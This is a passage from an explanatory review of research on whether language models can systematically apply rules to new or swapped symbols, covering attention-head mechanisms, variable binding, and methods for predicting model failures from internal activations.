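Swapping the meanings of familiar symbols and introducing unfamiliar ones both require a model to apply the supplied rules, but only swapping requires it to ignore a meaning it already knows. Swapping lowered scores more in almost every case, even though the prompts with unfamiliar symbols were longer. Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26% to 78% with the usual symbols, but with swapped meanings the score fell from 6% to 2%.

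QwQ's accuracy also depended on how the rules were written. With the same swapped symbols, it fell from 71% to 7% in a second, more detailed notation, although the model scored 98% in both notations with the usual symbols. A model that had really learned that "+" means subtraction should not depend so heavily on the notation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules nearly perfectly in short programs but not in the randomly generated ones, which typically take about 190 steps to run instead of 20. Errors accumulating over more steps explain part of the drop. The swap lowered the model's score on short programs by 3%. At the same rate per step, it should have kept about 0.97^9.5 ≈ 75% of its usual score on the long ones, which would be a score of 52%, but it scored 26%. The model seems to revert to the old meanings more often per step as programs get longer, though the two sets of programs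 also differ in structure.

In November 2026 CosmicAI, a research institute involved in the work, described this ability as rare and the problem as largely unsolved. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, however, and newer ones have done much better on a related task. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, told models which of four formal readings of "not" to use. Suppose that Ann is on duty if Bob is not, and Bob is on duty if Ann is not. Is Ann on duty? The answer is yes if a statement has to hold in only one consistent scenario, no if it has to hold in all of them, and undefined on a third reading. (On the fourth, the procedure for finding the answer never stops.)

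Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly, while three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading. The first two models also shared a default reading when the prompt specified none, so they were able to override that default when the prompt specified a different reading. The default is probably much weaker than the habit of reading "+" as addition, and the problems were all of one moderate size. It is not yet known whether these models could follow swapped operators through an 800-line program.

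### Attention heads that work with variables

If models only matched familiar text, they should fail completely on symbols they have never seen together. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside 13 open models for the reason they do not. Their main task gives a model two examples and an unfinished third:

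- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the rule ABB it would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so associations between them are no help, yet Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of attention head, which act in order of depth:

1. Symbol abstraction heads work at the last item of each example. At the second "iac", they find the matching token earlier in the example and copy its position, first, instead of its identity. They do the same at the second "ptest", so both places now hold the same variable, A.
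2. Symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each example, find A both times and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads look for A in the unfinished example, find "ks" and copy it to the output.

To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token plays different roles. "Iac, ilege, iac" follows ABA, while "ilege, iac, iac" follows ABB, and both end in "iac". If a head's output at that last token represents only the token, copying it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it represents the variable, the model should move from the ABA answer, "ks", towards the ABB answer, "ixe". A small number of heads had this effect, in the predicted layers and positions. Removing the most influential heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas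 in control experiments the researchers had to remove almost every head in the model to do the same.

The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models all had the three kinds of head and performed the task almost perfectly when given ten examples. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in letter-string and verbal analogies, although the verbal analogies relied on partly different heads.

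The variables are not entirely abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the particular tokens. A probe trained on one set of tokens could identify the rule with over 98% accuracy on a completely different set, so part of the encoding is independent of the tokens. But if later heads also respond to the token-specific part, a model could apply a rule correctly to some words and not to others.

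A model can also have a mechanism for applying a rule but use it too weakly. Wessel reports in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that the three stages already work when a model still gets most answers wrong. Patching in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. In the first case, the patch supplied a rule that the prompt did not contain. But one example is enough to determine the rule, so in the second case the models already had the information and a working way to apply it, but made too little use of either.

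### What makes the machinery form

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. To test whether a network used variables, they subtracted the average vector for A at the decisive token and added the average vector for B. They then measured how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give, which they call the flip rate.

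The flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. It was 5% in networks that had seen only 100 different tokens and two rules, but 95% with ten rules. Architecture mattered much less, and even a plain network without attention reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. These results support the coverage explanation and agree with the SCAN experiments in which a greater variety of verbs turned failure into success.

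In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to a single role during training, either A or B. When every token was restricted in this way, the networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. When the researchers then reversed the roles, networks with small vocabularies failed, while those with larger vocabularies passed. The networks that passed apparently included some whose flip rate had fallen sharply, so a low flip rate may not always mean that a network lacks a general rule.

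The small networks formed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but they applied the rule differently. They gradually rotated the encodings of the two candidate tokens until the right one was in position to become the output.

### Binding names to attributes

Retrieval heads can find "ks" only if the model has tied it to the variable A. The same need arises whenever a prompt describes several people. Given "Alice friendly, Bob tall" and asked about Bob, a model has to answer "tall". In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models do this with binding vectors, which act as labels. As Li and Webb describe it, the model adds one label to "Alice" and "friendly" and another to "Bob" and "tall":

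h(Bob) ≈ v(Bob) + b₂,  h(tall) ≈ v(tall) + b₂.

Here v is the encoding of the word itself and b₂ is the second label. To answer, the model looks up Bob's label and retrieves the attribute with the same label. Swapping the labels should therefore make it answer "friendly".

Yang and colleagues note that a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Each sum therefore holds only one word and one label, so adding vectors does not mix up the pairs here. The labels are simpler than the roles of agent and theme in semantic parsing, since they show only which items belong together.

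Li and Webb found that this mechanism also depends on varied data. In small networks trained on data where any token could serve as a name or an attribute, exchanging the labels changed the answer every time. It did so only 44% of the time when each token had always been one or the other, and 23% of the time when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found that models retrieve a bound item in three ways. If a list says that Bob is tall and a model is asked who is tall, it can find the name in the same place in the list as "tall" (positional), find the name paired with "tall" (lexical), or follow a pointer that leads directly to "Bob". The positional signal works well in short lists, but as the list grows it becomes blurred for entries in the middle, so a model that relied on position alone would tend to confuse those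 entries with their neighbours. The other two methods partly compensate.

### Induction heads and replaced symbols

Zhong, summarising work with Jiajun Song and Zhuoyan Xu, gives a simpler account of how models handle strange symbols. A model given the text "Henry and Blake had a long argument. Afterwards Henry said to" should continue with "Blake". Models can often still complete the sentence correctly when strings of punctuation marks replace both names.

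Zhong's explanation relies on a pair of attention heads in different layers. For each token, the first head records which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, finds a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. Given "A B C … A B", it copies the C that followed the earlier B. The pair can copy any tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training, but only if the second head can read what the first has written. In a small transformer that Zhong and colleagues trained, the directions the first head writes to and the second reads from suddenly became aligned when the model began to copy unfamiliar sequences.

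When the researchers removed induction heads from pretrained models, accuracy fell sharply on prompts with replaced symbols but not on normal ones. Zhong infers that models answer normal prompts largely from memorised associations and need induction heads when those associations are missing. The heads that predict variables, called symbolic induction heads, are mostly different ones. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.11) between how strongly a head copies literal sequences and how strongly it acts as a symbolic induction head. A model may therefore handle new symbols well in a task that needs only copying but badly in one that needs a variable.

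### Recall through two relations

A model cannot answer by copying alone when the prompt and the question use different words. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on prompts such as "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". The model has to match "Mary" to her earlier mention, then go from "dog" to its category. In the hardest items, neither step is a simple match and the question contains a negation. In one of them, a biro is Frida Kahlo's and a telephone is Meryl Streep's, and the question is what kind of thing the artist does not have.

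GPT-4 averaged 71.5% over the whole test, and every model scored below 40% on the hardest items. The models had learned most of the individual facts and did well when both steps were exact matches. Changing the word order lowered scores much less than changing the relations.

Ni and colleagues traced the attention heads that solve these tasks in Vicuna 33B. On the harder items, several important heads attended much less to the tokens they needed. Forcing the heads to attend to the right tokens raised accuracy to about the level of Llama 3 70B, and above it on negated items. This confirms that misdirected attention matters, but the intervention also identifies the relevant tokens for the model, and finding them is a large part of the task.

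A weaker intervention used whichever other head's attention pattern was closest to the correct one, and it also helped, but less. Ni and colleagues take this to mean that the model can attend correctly but does so in heads that are not connected to the rest of the circuit, which would be a routing failure. But the model has over 3,000 heads (60 layers of 52), so some patterns may have matched by chance.

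They also found heads that become active when a statement is true and others when it is false. Strengthening the appropriate heads and silencing the others raised accuracy by 17% in Vicuna 7B and 6% in Vicuna 33B. The researchers had to know the answer to decide which heads to strengthen, so this shows that the heads influence the output, but not that the models had already worked out the truth.

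### Two routes to an answer

Zhong's distinction between memorised associations and more general heads suggests how one model could both succeed and fail. When "+" has its usual meaning, both lead to the same answer. With an unfamiliar symbol, the model has no associations to use and must rely on the general heads. Swapping the meanings of familiar symbols is worse, because the associations then favour a wrong answer. Most of the models that Thimmaiah and colleagues tested did best with the usual meanings, less well with unfamiliar symbols and worst with swapped meanings. On this account, the exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, would be models whose general heads are strong enough to override the associations.

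This explanation is more plausible than either of the simpler views, because a model with only associations could not complete sequences of random tokens, and a model that applied rules perfectly would not lose 64 points when the notation changed. It does not explain every error, though. A model that subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis has linked the number to the right fruit, and its mistake is using the number in the calculation at all.

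The larger weakness of this explanation is that partial, fragile machinery could produce almost any score. Researchers have found the heads in short, artificial tasks but have not shown that models use them to run programs with swapped operators. If models do, strengthening the heads should change a wrong answer of 7 for 5 + 2 to 3 when "+" means subtraction, without changing answers in programs where "+" has its usual meaning.

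## Predicting failures from a model's internals

Failures are easy to explain after they happen. If a model applies a rule to one set of symbols but not to another, a researcher can attribute this to stronger associations with the second set, and could have given the opposite explanation if the scores had been reversed. A researcher who names the failing combinations before running the model can be shown to be wrong, because the model may get them right.

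Testing predictions can also distinguish between explanations that agree on all the familiar data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might represent a person's gender directly or use the person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations can hold up when researchers repeat their experiments, and only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar data can show which is right.

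A successful prediction proves little, however, if a much simpler method works as well. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied models that get stuck repeating themselves and found that a rule using only response length identified this failure almost perfectly. Researchers therefore need to compare predictions from hidden states with predictions that don't use the model's internals.

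### Adversarial Concept Search

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the interference explanation by ranking combinations of concepts by how much their features overlap. The ranking did not use the model's answers to questions that combine those concepts.

Results from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing signals from few measurements, show that an ideal decoder can recover overlapping features exactly if only a few are active at once. But recovery is exact only when there is no noise. Suppose a decoder has identified two active features, with directions (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ). Only the second feature contributes to the second coordinate, so the decoder can find that feature's strength by dividing the coordinate by sin θ. If noise adds 0.1 to the coordinate, the estimate is wrong by 0.1/sin θ, which is 0.1 when the directions are perpendicular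 and 0.58 when they are 10 degrees apart.

Lu and colleagues assume that noise of this kind affects the later layers of a language model. The theorem they rely on gives conditions under which recovery succeeds, but it doesn't show that recovery fails when those conditions aren't met, so the evidence for their explanation is experimental.

Their measure, compositional interference, is

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

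where a₁ to aₙ are the vectors for the n features that matter to a combination. The idea is to average each feature's absolute cosine with the others and take the largest average. The published formula also includes each feature's cosine with itself, which is always 1. The table works through both versions for three invented vectors.

| Feature | Cosines with the other two | Average with the others | Average as published |
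|---|---|---|---|
| "jump" (1, 0) | 0.6, 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| "left" (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "twice" (0, 1) | 0, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

"Left" overlaps most with the other two, so the combination scores 0.70, or 0.80 with the published formula. The formula's extra term doesn't change the ranking of combinations with the same number of features, but it can distort comparisons between combinations of different sizes. For example, it gives two perpendicular vectors a score of 0.50 and three a score of 0.33.

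### How well interference predicts errors

Lu and colleagues first trained 24 small transformers on SCAN, varying model size and the share of distinct commands each model saw, from 4% to 80%. They represented each word by its average hidden state across the commands containing it. An and Du's homomorphism error, by contrast, requires hidden states for the combined phrases.

Commands with higher interference failed significantly more often in 20 of the 24 models, and the other four were right more than 99% of the time. But the correlation between interference and correctness was weak. At its strongest it was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The trend mostly held among commands of the same length, though it was weaker for the shortest ones, where some errors looked like confusion between operators, such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

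Models trained on more of the commands also had word vectors that were closer to perpendicular. Poor coverage may therefore cause interference, in which case the two explanations would describe different stages of the same failure. This experiment varied the share of commands seen in training, so it doesn't show whether interference explains the failure on add-jump.

The second test used two-hop questions and Llama 3.2 3B. For "birth year of the author of *1984*", the researchers took one vector from "author of *1984*" and another from "birth year of George Orwell". They kept only questions for which the model could recall both facts. When they grouped the questions by interference, accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. For individual questions, the correlation was only −0.21. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation that interference doesn't explain,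 so the correlation for individual questions better indicates whether the method can identify a particular failure.

The third test asked for facts in ten languages other than English. Lu and colleagues compared the vector for an English phrase, such as "the capital of Spain is", with the main directions of variation in 8,000 texts in the other language. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is high if the model gets most of the questions ranked as riskiest wrong. A random ranking would score about the same as the failure rate. Interference beat this baseline in every language, by margins ranging from 0.06 for Korean (0.77 against 0.71) to 0.20 for Dutch (0.42 against 0.22). Recalling a fact in another language is a debatable example of systematic generalisation, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't usually treated as one.

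### Limits of the interference measure

The method depends partly on test results. Lu and colleagues used a validation set of 10% of the examples to choose which layer to measure, so they needed the model's answers to some combined questions before they could rank the rest.

Hidden states also tended to cluster by type of prompt or task, so they had to correct for this. They identified the clusters by inspecting plots, then subtracted each cluster's average from its members. Without this step, the correlation on two-hop questions changes from −0.21 to +0.18, so higher interference would predict success. The correction is reasonable because differences between clusters could hide the relationship within them. But when preprocessing can reverse the sign of a result, researchers should choose the method in advance and repeat the test on another model.

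A further test examined whether overlap predicts accuracy on whole topics, such as national capitals, within each language. Interference was significantly related to accuracy in only four of eleven languages, this time including English, while the smallest cosine between any two of the directions was significantly related to it in nine. Overlap seems to contain information about difficulty, but this result gives little support to the theory's formula.

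All the evidence is correlational. Rare facts, for example, might have poorly separated vectors and also be hard to recall for some other reason. A causal test would be to move two overlapping vectors apart, leave the rest of the model unchanged and check whether the model then combines them correctly. Lu and colleagues suggest fixing the errors by collecting more data on combinations with high interference, but they did not test whether training on such data works.

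### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict errors by taking a mechanism that a model uses when it answers correctly and checking whether the model also uses it on a new question.

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Llama 3 8B has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers find the directions that carry this variable by patching between familiar prompts. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then has three steps:

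1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its hidden state that should contain the variable.
2. Insert this part into several familiar prompts that the model already completes correctly.
3. Check whether the answers change as expected. If the variable is "first", each familiar prompt should now continue with its own first name.

If the answers don't change as expected, the model probably did not use its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and the method predicts an error. The expected value can come from the model's own answer, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correct answer. But the method would then miss errors where the model computes the wrong position and follows it consistently.

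Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with ten kinds of alteration. The table compares the method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one (AUROC), so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of the versions tested.

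| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with a name, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tests. On unaltered questions, the probe often did as well or better, so those results were a poor guide to which method would work better on the altered tests. On the name task, rewording the prompts reduced the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

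The results support the idea that correct answers depend on a mechanism that carries over to new inputs. However, some states in early layers predicted correctness poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

The method works only when the mechanism is known. For the exam questions, the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond the multiple-choice format, and the method predicted errors only slightly better than the model's confidence did. The alterations also left the task unchanged, so they mainly tested robustness to new names and wording. Predicting errors on two-hop questions would require a variable for the bridge entity, but some models answer such questions correctly even when the bridge entity can't be read from their internal representations.

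### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

A method that needs no account of the task would be easier to apply widely. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activations to measure how unusual an input is for that model. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typos, then added typos to new stories. When every word contained a typo, the number of active autoencoder features rose by nearly 30%.

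Their "energy score" combines two signs of unfamiliarity:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ matches the hidden state x, relative to the typical error s. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often it was active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength. When half the words contained errors, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

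The score also helped to choose training examples. Fine-tuning the small model on stories with high scores reduced its final loss on misspelled text by over 3% more than fine-tuning on those with the lowest scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, misspelling 5% of the words in exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with the number of misspellings. The two changes occur together, but this doesn't show that the extra features cause the wrong answers or can be used to identify which answers will be wrong.

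Suresh and colleagues also trained Llama to make its features on error-filled speech transcripts resemble those on clean text. Accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to unfamiliar input.

The study provides only weak evidence about where systematic generalisation ends, because it tested spelling, writing style, transcription errors and prompts designed to defeat safety training. The second term of the score also treats each feature separately, so a new combination of two common features adds nothing to it, though the combination might still raise the reconstruction error. A sentence that uses familiar words in new roles could therefore get a normal score and still cause the model to fail.

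### Simplified pictures that stop matching the model

Researchers often study a model by simplifying it, for instance by plotting its hidden states along the few directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the original model on new kinds of input.

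Two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 sequences containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which bracket closes one that opened at least ten positions earlier. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns with the bracket types changed, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

The second attention layer finds the matching bracket by comparing query and key vectors. Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors to the directions that accounted for most of their variation in 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often disagreed on new ones, where the original was still nearly perfect. Even with eight dimensions, it performed poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original usually handled. Someone relying on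 the simplified model would have predicted failures that did not occur.

A different simplification, which made each position attend only to its best match, erred in the opposite direction. It reproduced the original model's behaviour on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so predictions based on it would have missed some of the original's failures.

The first kind of error probably occurs because a direction that varies little in familiar data can still be needed for new data. Soulos and colleagues tested their SCAN network on a random split, so the same caution applies to the approximate vectors they substituted into it.

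Larger models trained on Java functions showed a similar gap when tested on other programming languages. The gap was widest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. A model with one simplified attention head, apparently an induction head, matched the original model on 75% of such predictions in Java and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in real code help to identify the right bracket.

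### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge bracket sequences. Every training sequence was consistent with two rules, so a model could check either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each bracket but is not properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, but different models followed different rules on sequences like this one.

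The researchers used only familiar sequences to look for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

The next table again uses AUROC, here to show how well different information predicted the rule in models held out from the analysis. In the last column, the held-out models also had a combination of depth and weight decay that none of the other models had.

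| Information used | Random held-out models | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, knowing how a model was trained helped more in predicting its failures than looking inside it. In new settings, the training details were almost useless, but attention patterns still helped. In 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions, a comparable attention head predicted, with a score of 0.76, which grammatical rule each model would follow.

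Li and colleagues then made the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of predictive head became less likely to follow the nesting rule, as expected. Models with another type became more likely to follow it, so that type of head had been reducing the rule-following it predicted. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads had almost no effect.

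The experiment also casts doubt on ablation results from familiar data. Equalising attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24). A component that seems unimportant in ordinary tests may still matter for new combinations, because it may have a backup that works only for familiar inputs.

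### Which analyses carry over to new data

Huang and colleagues found that causal features were the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues found that a useful predictor can have no causal role, or the opposite of the expected one. These results are compatible because Huang's team predicted whether individual answers were right, and Li's team predicted which rule a model had learned. Checking that the necessary mechanism is working on a question helps predict whether the answer is right. Any reliable sign of a rule is enough to identify it. Identifying the rule this way requires many comparable models whose behaviour on new data is already known, which researchers rarely have for large language models.

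Plots and simplified models are the least dependable guides, because the directions that stand out in familiar data may not be the ones a new task requires. Ordinary probes can have the same weakness, though they may still be useful when conditions change little. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that probes applied before a model starts answering predicted success in mathematics and coding much better than question length did. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), the 10% of corrupted prompts that a first-layer probe rated riskiest included 16.4–33.4% of all failures, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Such a probe can help identify which answers to check, though it doesn't explain why they are wrong.

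*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder test, a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe was barely distinguishable from guessing.
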